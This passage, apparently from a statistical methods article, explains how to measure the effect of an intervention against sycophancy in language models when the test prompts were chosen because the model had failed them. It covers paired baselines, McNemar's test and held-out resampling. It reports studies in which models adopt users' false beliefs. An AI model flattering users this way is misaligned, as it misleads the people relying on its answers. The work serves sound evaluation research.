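Most of the variation therefore came from batching, in which a server processes several requests together to save time. Batch size can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the reply then follows from a different word. Xu and colleagues suggest that the remaining changes came from other customers' requests on the same server, or from variation deeper in the system that a user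 can't control.

The effect is larger on borderline cases. The team chose a set of 1,163 problems that included many near the model's limit, and the result changed between two greedy runs on 18.9% of them. When the team compared success rates over 128 sampled answers, only 0.8% of the problems moved from mostly solved to mostly unsolved or the reverse. A tester who selects prompts that failed in a greedy run can therefore still see a false improvement on a greedy rerun. A judge model at temperature zero presumably has the same weakness, so it is worth having it label some replies twice.

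A greedy result can also stay the same when the underlying failure rate has changed. In Cacioli's comparison of the two Llama versions, 425 questions changed reliably over ten sampled answers, but 179 of them had the same greedy result both times. The greedy result changed on 329 questions, 83 of which showed no reliable change across the sampled answers.

### What sycophancy tests have measured

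Several sycophancy studies have repeated their tests and found that the overall rate hardly changed. This doesn't show that the same prompts failed each time. The example pool would produce about 250 failures on every run whether ρ was 0, 1/3 or 1. Only the standard deviation across runs would differ, from about 14 prompts at ρ = 0 to 11 at ρ = 1/3 and 0 at ρ = 1. A stable total of about 250 could therefore occur with a false fall of 75 points or with no false fall.

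One of these studies comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*. They asked three Chinese models yes-or-no questions, with and without a statement of what the user believed. For 100 of the questions, they repeated the test ten times. With the models' reasoning mode off, a false belief turned correct answers into incorrect ones at these average rates:

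| Model | Correct answers that became incorrect | Standard deviation over ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5.1% | 1.4 points |
| DeepSeek | 6.6% | 3.6 points |
| Doubao | 5.0% | 4.1 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the main patterns were reasonably stable, but they report only averages and standard deviations across the passes, not counts for each question. Those summaries reveal little about repeatability. In the full set of 12,165 questions, the models answered about half correctly before the user stated a belief. If the same was true of the 100, and each correct answer had the same 5% chance of changing, luck alone would give a standard deviation of roughly 3 points. The standard deviations for DeepSeek and Doubao are no smaller than that, so they are not evidence that the same questions changed each time.

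The figure for Qwen is about half of what luck would give, which suggests that its results were more repeatable. In another comparison, the researchers added an instruction not to accommodate the user's view, and 12.0% of Qwen's uncertain answers became incorrect, with a standard deviation of zero. Luck would rarely produce the same rate ten times in a row, so Qwen probably changed its answers to the same questions each time. But ten passes with a handful of changes in each are too few to estimate ρ, especially as the set of initially correct answers could vary from pass to pass.

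Two other studies repeated their tests at different temperatures. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one model play a stubborn user who argued for a false belief for up to 25 turns. They counted a collapse when the model under test asserted the belief as true. With DeepSeek V4 Pro and 100 questions, they tried four temperatures from 0 to 1. Depending on the temperature, 45% to 51% of the conversations had collapsed by turn 5, and 91% to 93% by turn 25. Tang and colleagues conclude that temperature has little effect, but they don't report which questions collapsed in each run.

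By turn 25, no run had more than nine uncollapsed questions left, so any two runs must have had at least 82 collapsed questions in common. This overlap is little evidence of repeatability, since two runs with unrelated results would share about as many. But a pool failure rate above 90% limits the false fall to about 9 points at most.

The overlap between runs is much less certain by turn 5. The runs with collapse rates of 45% and 47% could have shared anywhere from 0 to 45 collapsed questions. If they shared all 45, a tester who kept only the questions that collapsed in the first run would have seen no improvement in the second. If every question was equally likely to collapse, they would have shared about 21, and the tester would have seen the collapse rate drop from 100% to about 47%. The simulated user also adds some randomness, because it writes new objections in each conversation.

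Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test in *Beacon*. They showed a model a user's message with two possible replies, one principled and one sycophantic, and asked which showed stronger reasoning. GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice on 5 of 75 items at temperature 0.1 and on 3 at temperature 0.5. It must therefore have passed at least two of the first five at 0.5, so a tester who had kept only those five would have seen failures drop by at least 40% after a change in temperature alone. Five items are too few to show how large such a drop usually is.

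Mixtral 8×7B, another model in the study, failed three items at each of the four temperatures. Each time, one was about creativity or media and two were about relationships or ethics. They may well be the same three items, but the published tables give only totals by topic. GPT-4o's failures rose to 14 at temperature 2.0, which Pandey and colleagues attributed to replies that no longer followed the required A-or-B format. Counting such replies separately from sycophantic ones would keep them from distorting both μ and ρ.

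A limited search of recent preprints found no study that reports, prompt by prompt, how often sycophantic replies recur. Some researchers have collected data that could show this. Gupta and colleagues, for example, drew 20 replies per question, enough to estimate ρ, but used them to compare different wordings of the user's objection. When the objection named a specific answer, the model adopted the user's answer 14 to 50 percentage points more often. A value of ρ estimated with one wording may therefore not apply to another.

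Huang and Zhang provide indirect evidence that not all sycophantic changes are borderline cases. They replayed the same answer with and without an objection from the user, to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. Objections had more effect on items where a model's own answers were divided, but in the most affected models, about half of the total effect came from items that the model had always answered the same way before. Luck in the model's original answers can't explain those changes. This doesn't show whether the same objection would change the same answers on another run. To find out, a tester would have to repeat the objection several times for each item.

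## Running the unmodified model again beside the intervention

To measure what a particular intervention did, a tester has to run the unmodified model again alongside the modified one, on the same failure-selected prompts, and compare the new replies. She needs this comparison even if she already knows that half of the list passes on a rerun. Both runs include the same prompts that got onto the list through one unlucky reply, so the false improvement is the same in both and disappears when she subtracts one failure rate from the other.

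### What each step prevents

The tester first fixes the list of prompts and does not change it afterward. If she edits it as results come in, she is selecting prompts a second time. For example, she might discard a prompt as badly worded after seeing the modified model fail it, without checking the prompts it passed as carefully.

She then excludes the responses used to select the prompts from the baseline. They are all failures, so including even one per prompt would raise the baseline failure rate and make the intervention look better than it is.

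Next, she generates the same number of new replies to every prompt in each arm, starting a new conversation each time. If the test has several turns, she generates a whole conversation instead of a single reply. Equal numbers matter most when she counts failed prompts instead of averaging over replies. On the 250 kept prompts of the worked example, the unmodified model fails 50% of the prompts when it replies once to each, but fails 69% at least once when it replies twice. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect when they counted the problems a model gained and lost during training. An untrained model evaluated at only two points seemed to gain 4 problems and lose 5. With four evaluations, as many as the trained models had, the typical counts rose to 10 and 8.

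The tester should run both arms at the same time, sending the requests for each prompt close together and in random order. If she ran the baseline arm on Monday and the intervention arm on Friday, the effect of any update the provider made in between would be counted as an effect of the intervention. Interleaving also exposes both arms to the same server load, which can change results through batching.

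As in a plain rerun, everything except the intervention has to stay the same, including the maximum reply length and the way the tester reaches the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares replies to the same 1,000 forum posts through the models' chat interfaces and through their APIs, and finds different rates of sycophancy. A tester who collected the failed prompts in a chat product therefore can't run one arm there and the other through the API.

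An identical length limit can still affect the arms differently. Xu and colleagues trained a model on a wordier model's answers, and the share of its replies that hit the limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. Under that limit, their most effective training method appeared to do the most damage. An instruction to be frank could also make replies longer, and the limit might then cut off the criticism. The tester should count the cut-off replies in each arm.

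After collecting all the replies, the tester removes anything that shows which arm they came from, shuffles them, and has one version of the judge label them all with the same instructions. If the intervention is a system prompt, the tester also leaves it out of the judge's input. If the input revealed which replies came from the intervention, and this led the judge to label one in ten of the sycophantic ones as not sycophantic, a failure rate of 30% would be recorded as 27%.

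Changing the judge between arms can distort the comparison. In *FIGS*, a sycophancy benchmark of simulated ten-turn conversations, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) reran an older benchmark and found that a change in grading alone could move the number of flagged answers from 40 to 93 on the same set of answers. For their own benchmark they chose a judge with publicly released weights, so that no provider could change it without notice.

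Finally, for each prompt, the tester subtracts the share of intervention replies that failed from the share of baseline replies that failed. The average of these differences over all prompts is the estimated effect. Calculating the difference for each prompt first gives every prompt equal weight, however many usable replies it has. If a prompt has no usable replies in one arm, she leaves it out of both and reports how many prompts she excluded this way.

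### The 70 points in the worked example

Suppose the intervention cuts the failure rate of every prompt by 40%, so that a prompt with *p* = 0.5 now fails 30% of the time. The tester applies it to the 250 prompts she kept from the pool of 1,000. On average, she sees these results:

| Replies to the 250 kept prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Selection draws | 250 | 100% |
| Fresh draws, unmodified model | 125 | 50% |
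| Fresh draws, with the intervention | 75 | 30% |

The naive comparison shows a fall of 70 points, from 100% to 30%. Of these, 50 points are false improvement, which the unmodified model also shows on any rerun of this list, and the intervention accounts for the other 20. The intervention therefore prevented 20 of every 50 failures that would otherwise have happened, or 40%, and a tester who reported "70% fewer sycophantic replies" would be overstating its effect.

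The fresh baseline can also show whether the intervention makes failures more frequent, which is impossible to detect when the failure rate starts at 100%. If the kept prompts failed 70% of the time with the intervention, that would be 20 points above the fresh baseline of 50%.

Pulipaka and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on selected scenarios. They wrote two scenarios for each of 500 places in their benchmark and tried both on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If the model failed only one, they kept that one, and otherwise they chose at random. They then held new conversations under an ordinary system prompt and under one that told the model to put accuracy first. DeepSeek's failure rate on the 390 sycophancy scenarios was 42.3% with the ordinary prompt and 7.4% with the accuracy prompt. This difference of about 35 points doesn't depend on the replies used to select the scenarios, which would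 have made a poor baseline because the selection favoured failures.

### How precise the difference is

The estimated effect is still partly due to chance, because both arms use sampled replies. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard way to calculate this uncertainty for two models that answer the same questions, and the same calculation applies to one model with and without an intervention.

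Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the failure rate of prompt *i* with the unmodified model and *q*<sub>i</sub> its failure rate with the intervention. A single pass-or-fail result has variance *p*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>) in the baseline arm and *q*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>i</sub>) in the intervention arm. With *K* independent replies per arm, the measured difference for the prompt varies around its true value, *p*<sub>i</sub> − *q*<sub>i</sub>, with variance

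(*p*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>) + *q*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>i</sub>)) / *K*

The true differences also vary, since an intervention may help some prompts more than others. If ω² is the variance of *p*<sub>i</sub> − *q*<sub>i</sub> across prompts, and *v* is the average of *p*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>) + *q*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>i</sub>), then over *n* prompts

variance of the average difference = (ω² + *v*/*K*) / *n*

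On the 250 kept prompts, *p* averages 0.5 and *p*² averages 0.3125, so *p*(1 − *p*) averages 0.1875. With *q* = 0.6*p*, *q*(1 − *q*) averages 0.3 − 0.36 × 0.3125, which is also 0.1875, so *v* = 0.375. The true difference for each prompt is 0.4*p*. Its variance is 0.16 times the variance of *p*, so ω² = 0.16 × 0.0625 = 0.01.

With one reply per arm, the variance of the average difference is (0.01 + 0.375)/250 = 0.00154. Its square root, the standard error, is 3.9 points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives the 95% margin, so the tester would report a fall of 20 ± 7.7 points. With five replies per arm, the variance drops to (0.01 + 0.075)/250 = 0.00034, and the margin drops to ± 3.6 points.

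These margins assume that the average difference follows a bell curve, which is a good approximation only with enough prompts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars tend to be much too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and recommends other methods, including Bayesian ones. A list of 250 prompts is near the lower end of the safe range, and a list of 40 is well below it.

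### More prompts or more draws

With a fixed number of replies per arm, using more prompts is always at least as precise as drawing more replies per prompt. If *N* is the total number of replies in each arm, so that *N* = *nK*, the variance becomes

ω²/*n* + *v*/*N*

Adding prompts reduces the ω² part and leaves the other part unchanged. How much this helps depends on how much the intervention's effect varies between prompts.

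In the example, the intervention cuts every failure rate by the same proportion, so ω² is small. Five replies to each of 250 prompts give a margin of ± 3.6 points, and one reply to each of 1,250 prompts gives ± 3.4. Drawing more replies per prompt is the better choice here, because the tester would need about 5,000 candidates to find 1,250 failures, instead of 1,000 to find 250, and the margin would shrink by only 0.2 points.

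Suppose a different intervention completely fixes 40% of the prompts, whatever their failure rates, and has no effect on the rest. The average failure rate again falls from 50% to 30%, but ω² is 0.085 instead of 0.01, and *v* is 0.3. The margin is still ± 7.7 points with one reply per arm. It is ± 4.7 with five, and would be ± 3.6 with an unlimited number of replies to the same 250 prompts. One reply per arm to each of 1,250 prompts would give ± 3.4. The tester gains more from finding new prompts than from collecting more replies to the same ones, because the main uncertainty is which prompts the intervention can fix.

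The table shows the 95% margins in points for 250 prompts. The last column gives the margins for an alternative design in which the tester randomly assigns half the prompts to each arm.

| Replies per prompt in each arm | Same prompts in both arms, every *p* cut by 40% | Same prompts in both arms, 40% of prompts fixed | Half the prompts in each arm, every *p* cut by 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 7.7 | ± 7.7 | ± 11.9 |
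| 2 | ± 5.5 | ± 6.0 | ± 9.2 |
| 5 | ± 3.6 | ± 4.7 | ± 7.0 |
| 10 | ± 2.7 | ± 4.2 | ± 6.1 |
| Unlimited | ± 1.2 | ± 3.6 | ± 5.1 |

With only one reply per arm, the tester can't distinguish an intervention that helps somewhat on every prompt from one that fixes some prompts and not others, because both give the same average results and the same margin. The tester needs at least two replies per arm to estimate ω², and more to estimate it well.

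Published measurements mostly favour drawing extra replies to each question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models question by question and found that chance differences between replies usually contributed more uncertainty than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the result to be significant if the comparison ignores which questions each one got right. Matching the results by question, or averaging many replies to each question, lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the balance may differ for a sycophancy intervention.

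Some testers set the temperature to zero so that they need fewer draws. Miller advises against this, because it changes the behaviour under test and can increase the differences between questions. Suppose the most likely reply to a prompt is sycophantic whenever *p* is above one half. At temperature zero, the unmodified model would fail 50% of the kept prompts in the example. If the intervention cut every *p* by 40%, the model would still fail only the prompts that started above 0.83, about 11% of those kept. The tester would measure a fall of 39 points, but the fall for users who receive sampled replies would be 20 points.

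### Why the same prompts belong in both arms

Assigning half the prompts to each arm at random also removes the false improvement, since neither half is more likely to contain prompts that failed by bad luck. Medical trials split patients this way because a doctor can't undo a treatment to see what would have happened without it. A chat model that starts a new conversation has no memory of the last one, so a tester can run every prompt with and without the intervention.

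Splitting the prompts between the arms reduces precision because one half may by chance contain more of the prompts that fail often. With one reply per prompt and 125 prompts in each arm, the variance of the difference is 0.25/125 + 0.21/125, which gives a margin of ± 11.9 points, compared with ± 7.7 for the paired design. The margin is wider partly because the split design uses 250 replies and the paired design uses 500. If the tester collects a second reply to each prompt, the split design also uses 500 replies, but its margin is still ± 9.2 points.

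Using the same prompts for both runs reduces the variance of the estimated difference in failure rates, because prompts that fail often without the intervention tend to fail often with it too. Miller shows that the reduction is twice the covariance of the two failure rates, divided by the number of prompts. In the example, the covariance is 0.6 × 0.0625 = 0.0375. With two separate sets of 250 prompts, the variance would be 0.46/250. Pairing reduces it to (0.46 − 0.075)/250, the same 0.00154 as before.

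### How many prompts a test needs

Miller turns the variance formula around to give the number of prompts a tester needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of δ at the usual 5% significance level,

*n* = 7.85 × (ω² + *v*/*K*) / δ²

The table applies this to prompts like the 250 in the example, with interventions that cut every failure rate by 40%, 20% or 10%.

| True fall on the list | Prompts needed with 1 reply per arm | Prompts needed with 5 replies per arm |
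|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 76 | 17 |
| 10 points | 307 | 63 |
| 5 points | 1,209 | 244 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts. With 250 prompts, the tester has a good chance of detecting a fall of 11 points or more if she collects one reply per arm, and a fall of about 5 points or more if she collects five replies per arm. The figure of 17 prompts in the top row shouldn't be taken literally, because 17 is far too few for the bell-curve approximation. The tester has to estimate ω² and *v* from earlier data with several replies per prompt or, if she has none, from a small pilot.

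### Prompts that share a scenario

The formulas so far treat the prompts as independent, but many test sets contain several versions of one scenario, such as the café budget with five different introductions. An intervention that fixes one version will probably fix the others, so five versions provide less information than five unrelated prompts.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such sets. For each group of related prompts, the tester adds up how far each measured difference *d*<sub>i</sub> lies from the overall average difference *d̄*, and then squares the total:

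standard error = (1/*n*) × √( Σ<sub>groups</sub> ( Σ<sub>prompts in group</sub> (*d*<sub>i</sub> − *d̄*) )² )

If the prompts in a group respond alike, their deviations have the same sign and add up to a large total. If they respond independently, the deviations mostly cancel, and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one. Miller applied the single-model version of this formula to three question sets. The clustered standard error was 1.1 times the ordinary one on RACE-H, a set of reading questions; 1.9 times on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages; and 3 times on DROP, another reading test with many questions per passage.

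If the 250 prompts were really 50 scenarios in five versions each, with the same failure rates for all versions of a scenario, the margin for the intervention that fixes 40% of the prompts would be ± 8.6 points instead of ± 4.7 with five replies per arm. A measured fall of 7 points would then look significant only if the tester ignored the grouping.

Selecting prompts the model has already failed probably makes the problem worse. When the model often fails one version of a scenario, it tends to fail the others too, so most versions of that scenario end up on the list. A pool with many scenarios can therefore produce a list with only a few.

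Clustered standard errors also become unreliable when there are few groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from a larger collection, sometimes one problem from each of 100 templates and sometimes ten variants from each of ten. The standard deviation of the model's score was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 with ten. Qiu also computed error bars by resampling whole templates, which works on the same principle as clustered errors. Intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 85% of the time with ten templates, and 53% of the time on coding tasks from two software projects.

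Qiu found that data from outside the test set could fill this gap. Qiu used earlier results to see how alike the problems from one source were, and widened the ordinary intervals to match. This brought their success rate back to between 93% and 98% for single-attempt scores on the mathematics problems. A sycophancy tester could do the same with results from an earlier intervention on the same kind of scenarios, but starting with more scenarios and fewer versions of each is simpler.

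### McNemar's test

When each arm has one reply per prompt, a common way to test the difference is McNemar's test, which looks only at prompts whose result differs between the arms. In the example, the 250 prompts divide like this on average:

| | Fails with the intervention | Passes with the intervention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails with the unmodified model | 47 | 78 | 125 |
| Passes with the unmodified model | 28 | 97 | 125 |
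| Total | 75 | 175 | 250 |

The 47 prompts that fail in both arms and the 97 that pass in both don't show which arm is better. Of the other 106, the intervention does better on 78 and worse on 28. The intervention does better on a given prompt with probability *p*(1 − *q*), which averages 0.3125 over the list, and worse with probability (1 − *p*)*q*, which averages 0.1125.

If the intervention has no effect, *q* equals *p*, and the two probabilities are the same for every prompt. Each changed result is then equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. With *b* prompts changing one way and *c* the other, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which uses the test to compare results on the same 164 coding problems under different instructions, gives the statistic as

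χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

In the example, χ² is 50²/106, or about 23.6. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and one this high would occur by chance fewer than once in 100,000 tests. When few prompts change, the tester can calculate the coin-toss probability exactly instead. She should also report the size of the effect, (*b* − *c*)/*n* = 50/250, or 20 points as before, with its margin, because χ² doesn't show how large the improvement is.

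If the intervention had no effect, about 47 prompts would go from fail to pass between two sets of fresh draws, and about 47 would go from pass to fail. The tester would correctly find no evidence of an improvement.

McNemar's test is invalid if the tester uses the selection draws as her baseline, because every kept prompt failed its selection draw and none can go from pass to fail. If the intervention had no effect, about 125 of the 250 prompts would still pass on the rerun. That would give about 125 changes from fail to pass and 0 from pass to fail, for a χ² of about 125. The chance of a fair coin landing the same way 125 times in a row is about 1 in 2 × 10<sup>37</sup>, so the tester would conclude that the intervention had certainly worked.

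A harmful intervention would also pass the test. If it raised the failure rate on these prompts to 70%, about 75 of them would still go from fail to pass. The test assumes that changes in both directions are equally likely when the intervention has no effect, but the model had already failed every selected prompt, so none can go from pass to fail. Using more prompts makes the false result more statistically significant.

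The same bias can return even with a fresh baseline. Suppose the unmodified model fails 125 prompts in that baseline, and the tester reports that the intervention "fixed" 78 of them, or 62%. Without any intervention, 47 of the 125, or 38%, would have passed on another run. She has selected on failure again, this time using the same replies she is comparing against. She also has to count the 28 prompts that passed in the baseline but failed with the intervention.

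Liu and colleagues avoided this by grouping the questions according to a reply the model gave before the user stated any belief. Within those groups, they compared replies with and without their instruction not to accommodate the user's view. Chance can affect the reply used for grouping, but it affects both sides of the comparison equally.

McNemar's test can't be applied directly when each arm has several replies per prompt. Pairing the five baseline replies to each prompt with the five intervention replies would give 1,250 pairs, and the test would treat pairs from the same prompt as if they came from different prompts. The tester can instead use the average difference with its margin of error, or shuffle the arm labels among the replies to each prompt many times and count how often the shuffled labels give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

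Cacioli shuffled labels to check how many questions had reliably changed between two versions of a model. Between the two Llama versions, 321 questions improved, while 95% of the shuffles produced at most 229. Between the two Qwen versions, 254 questions got worse, which looks alarming on its own, but shuffled labels could produce up to 299, so chance could explain it.

### Two identical baseline arms

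A tester can check the procedure by adding a third arm that runs the unmodified model again but is handled exactly like the intervention arm, with its own label, its own requests and the same blind judging. Any difference between this arm and the original baseline is then due to either chance or a fault in the test.

In the example, two baseline arms should differ by no more than 7.6 points in 95% of tests with one reply per prompt, and by no more than 3.4 points with five. A larger gap suggests, for example, that the arms ran at different times or used different settings, or that the judge could tell them apart. The tester should run the third arm separately. If she instead splits one set of baseline replies in half afterwards, both halves will have gone through the same process, and the check can't detect a difference in how she handled the arms.

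In one of Xu and colleagues' greedy reruns, a model seemed to learn 6 problems and lose 9, although it had not been trained between the two runs. If someone had trained it in between, they could easily have reported that training destroyed more ability than it added.

Pulipaka and colleagues reran three of their models, and the sycophancy failure rates moved by 3 to 5 points. If luck affected the results on their 390 scenarios about as much as in the example, two runs would typically differ by about 3 points, so these shifts are not surprising. The accuracy prompt had a much larger effect, lowering the failure rates of the eight models by between 24 and 57 points.

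The identical arms can also catch a mistake that is easy to make with several draws. Suppose a tester wants five baseline replies per prompt and already has one from selection, so she generates only four more. The selection draw failed every time and the four fresh draws fail 50% of the time, so the baseline comes out at

(1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 60%

The failure rate with the intervention is still 30%, so she reports a fall of 30 points instead of 20. An intervention with no effect would appear to lower the failure rate by 10 points. If she makes the mistake in only one of the two baseline arms, they will differ by 10 points, well outside the expected 3.4. If she makes it in both, both will show 60% and the check won't detect the mistake.

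Generating more replies reduces the bias from counting the selection draw, but doesn't make it safe to ignore. With 20 baseline replies, including that draw, the baseline is 52.5%, which is only 2.5 points too high. But the margin of error has also shrunk, to ±2.1 points, so an intervention that does nothing could still produce a significant result.

A single comparison of identical arms can mislead. About one in twenty will fall outside the 95% range even when nothing is wrong, and a small fault may stay within it. Xu and colleagues obtained their eleven baselines without extra work because each training run they tested began with an evaluation of the same untrained model. A team that tests several interventions on one list of prompts can do the same by running a fresh baseline beside each of them.

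## Using separate draws to choose prompts and to measure them

A tester who already has several baseline replies to every candidate prompt may not need to run the unmodified model again. With held-out re-sampling, she can use some of those replies to choose which prompts to keep, and measure the failure rate only on the rest (the held-out draws).

In the 1,000-prompt pool, she would run every prompt twice, keep the 250 or so that failed on the first run, and check how those did on the second. About 125 of them would fail again, so her baseline would be 50%, the same as fresh draws would give.

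A tester who starts with no replies needs 2,000 for held-out re-sampling, including 750 from the second run for prompts she drops. If she selects prompts first and reruns only the ones she keeps, she needs 1,250. Held-out re-sampling makes more sense when the replies already exist, as with the 20 per question that Gupta and colleagues drew.

### Why the held-out rate is unbiased

Let S<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the tester keeps prompt *i*, and H<sub>i</sub> be 1 if its held-out reply fails. S<sub>i</sub> depends only on the selection draws. For a prompt with a given failure rate p<sub>i</sub>, the held-out reply is independent of those draws, so

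P(H<sub>i</sub> = 1 | S<sub>i</sub> = 1) = p<sub>i</sub>

For kept prompts, the probability of failure on the selection draw is 1, because prompts are kept only if the model fails them on that draw. The held-out draws are not used to choose prompts, so the expected failure rate on them, averaged over the kept prompts, is the true average failure rate of those prompts.

Statisticians call the general method sample splitting. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reviews it alongside other ways to measure something chosen by looking at data. Sample splitting works with any selection rule, even an improvised one, as long as the two parts of the data are independent. A tester can therefore drop badly worded prompts by eye, provided she hasn't looked at the held-out replies. Most alternatives require an exact mathematical description of the selection rule.

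She has to split the replies to each prompt, not the prompts. If she selected failures from 500 prompts and reserved the other 500 for measurement, she would have no held-out replies to the prompts she selected. Neufeld and colleagues give the same warning about picking the best of several candidates.

### Double dipping

Neuroscientists call the underlying mistake double dipping, which means using the same data to choose what to analyse and then to analyse it. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues examined 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one such analysis in 57 of them (42%), though they did not think all 57 were wrong in their main claims.

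They also showed how large the distortion can be. Volunteers in a scanner looked at pictures and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The team used all the scanning runs to select the spots in the brain that responded differently between conditions. They split the runs only after this selection, training a program on the odd-numbered runs to guess the task from brain activity and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The program was right more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, but it did equally well when random numbers replaced the brain data.

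When the team selected the spots without using the test data, accuracy on the task fell to chance. The program could still tell which kind of object a person was looking at, but with about 75% accuracy instead of over 90%. Part of the apparent effect was real, as with the 70-point fall in the worked example.

A later case involved regression to the mean directly. *Pitfalls in post hoc analyses of population receptive field data* (Stoll, Infanti and colleagues, 2022) showed that sorting measurements into groups and then comparing the groups on the same measurements produces false changes. In the blog post *When the hole changes the pigeon* (2022), the same four researchers describe how this kind of error led to the retraction of a *Current Biology* article.

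Choosing sycophancy prompts using all the replies and only then setting some aside as "held out" is equivalent to dividing the runs too late. Suppose the tester has two replies to each prompt, keeps every prompt with at least one failure, and treats the failure as the selection draw and the other reply as the held-out draw. About 375 prompts qualify, and in 125 of them the other reply is also a failure. Her baseline would be 33%, although the model's true failure rate on these prompts is 45.8%. The baseline is now too low instead of too high, which makes the intervention look worse than it is. She can avoid this by assigning the roles before she sees any results, for example by the order in which she generated the replies.

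The held-out draws also stop protecting against regression to the mean if the tester uses them to sort the kept prompts. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of nerve cells grouped by their activity before a treatment. The least active cells seem to become more active afterwards, even when the treatment has no effect on the population as a whole. If the tester labels prompts "hard" because all their held-out replies failed, those prompts will likewise seem to improve most when retested.

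### What can link two draws

Two replies to the same prompt can share a cause other than the prompt's failure rate, in which case the held-out draw is not independent of the draw used to choose the prompt.

Some test software caches each reply and returns it when the same request is sent again. The held-out draw would then copy the selection draw, and every kept prompt would fail again. A cache that affects only some prompts is harder to notice. If it returned the stored reply for one prompt in ten, the baseline in the example would be 55% instead of 50%. Many providers also store their computations on the input text to save time, but this does no harm as long as the model samples a new reply.

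A fixed seed, the number that starts the random number generator, can have the same effect, because the same seed tends to reproduce the same reply. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026), a study of how AI agents recover when their tools fail, points out that deterministic reruns check whether a result is reproducible but do not increase the sample size. Counting how many pairs of replies match word for word is a quick way to detect either problem, because long replies seldom match at ordinary temperatures.

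The judge should label each reply in a separate call, without seeing the other replies to that prompt. If it labels two replies together, it may mark the second as sycophantic because it just marked the first that way, which would raise the held-out rate. The labels for a prompt are still independent if the judge makes the same mistake on every reply to it.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend splitting brain-imaging data by whole scanning runs, since measurements within a run influence one another. A tester can similarly make separate passes through the candidate pool, taking all the selection draws in one pass and all the held-out draws in another. A temporary server fault would then be less likely to affect both replies to a prompt.

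### How many draws to select on

With more than two replies per prompt, the tester has to decide how many to use for selection. If she keeps a prompt only when every selection draw failed, using more replies for selection leaves her with fewer prompts and fewer replies to measure each one. The table shows this for 1,000 candidates with five baseline replies each.

| Selection draws | Prompts kept | Held-out draws per prompt | Held-out failure rate | 95% margin |
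|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 4 | 50% | ± 4.1 points |
| 2 | 125 | 3 | 62.5% | ± 5.8 points |
| 3 | 78 | 2 | 70% | ± 7.8 points |
| 4 | 55 | 1 | 75% | ± 11.4 points |

The held-out rate is unbiased in every row. The rates differ because each rule selects different prompts, as in the earlier table of selection rules. A stricter rule gives less precise results because going from one selection draw to three cuts the held-out replies from about 1,000 to about 156. Neufeld and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off in which using more information for selection leaves less for measurement.

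One selection draw is therefore best for measuring an average effect on prompts that sometimes fail. Two or three suit a tester who wants to study persistent failures and has a large enough pool. In either case, the tester can use the held-out draws as the baseline in the paired analysis described earlier, with the same number of intervention replies per prompt.

### Swapping the two halves

In the basic design, the selection draws contribute nothing to the measurement. The tester can recover some of that information by selecting on the first reply and measuring on the second, then doing the reverse and combining the results. *De-Biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (2024) describes this method, called cross-fitting, as a way to avoid double dipping while making fuller use of the data.

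In the example, each direction gives a list of about 250 prompts, of which about 125 fail on the held-out draw. Together, the two lists have 500 entries and 250 held-out failures, or 50%. They contain 375 different prompts, because the 125 that failed both times are on both lists. Those 125 have to count twice, because removing the duplicates would leave 125 failures among 375 prompts, or 33%, the same wrong figure as before.

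In general, a prompt with failure rate *p* gets onto each list with probability *p*, so it has an expected weight of 2*p* in the combined result. The estimate tends towards

Σ(2*p*<sub>i</sub> × *p*<sub>i</sub>) / Σ(2*p*<sub>i</sub>) = Σ*p*<sub>i</sub>² / Σ*p*<sub>i</sub>

which is the expected rerun rate after selection on one draw. The earlier calculation that compared every pair of replies to a prompt extends this to any number of draws, with each reply taking both roles in turn.

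The intervention arm needs the same weights. Suppose the intervention again cuts every failure rate by 40%. If each prompt counts once for every list it is on, the failure rate with the intervention is 30%, and the measured effect is 20 points, which is correct. If the tester counts each of the 375 prompts once, but only in the intervention arm, she gets 27.5% and overstates the effect by 2.5 points.

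Swapping narrows the margin on the baseline rate from ± 6.2 points to ± 5.4. Treating the 500 entries as independent would give ± 4.4, which is too narrow because the two directions use the same replies. The tester should instead treat each prompt and its duplicate entry as one unit when calculating the margin.

The combined 50% is the average result of selecting on one draw. The merged list of 375 prompts would have a lower failure rate on a rerun, 45.8%. If a team plans to reuse one particular list, it should select in one direction only or generate fresh draws. A team that swaps the draws has to repeat the whole selection in each direction, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress for brain data, and that includes any step where it removed prompts by hand.

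### When held-out draws are enough

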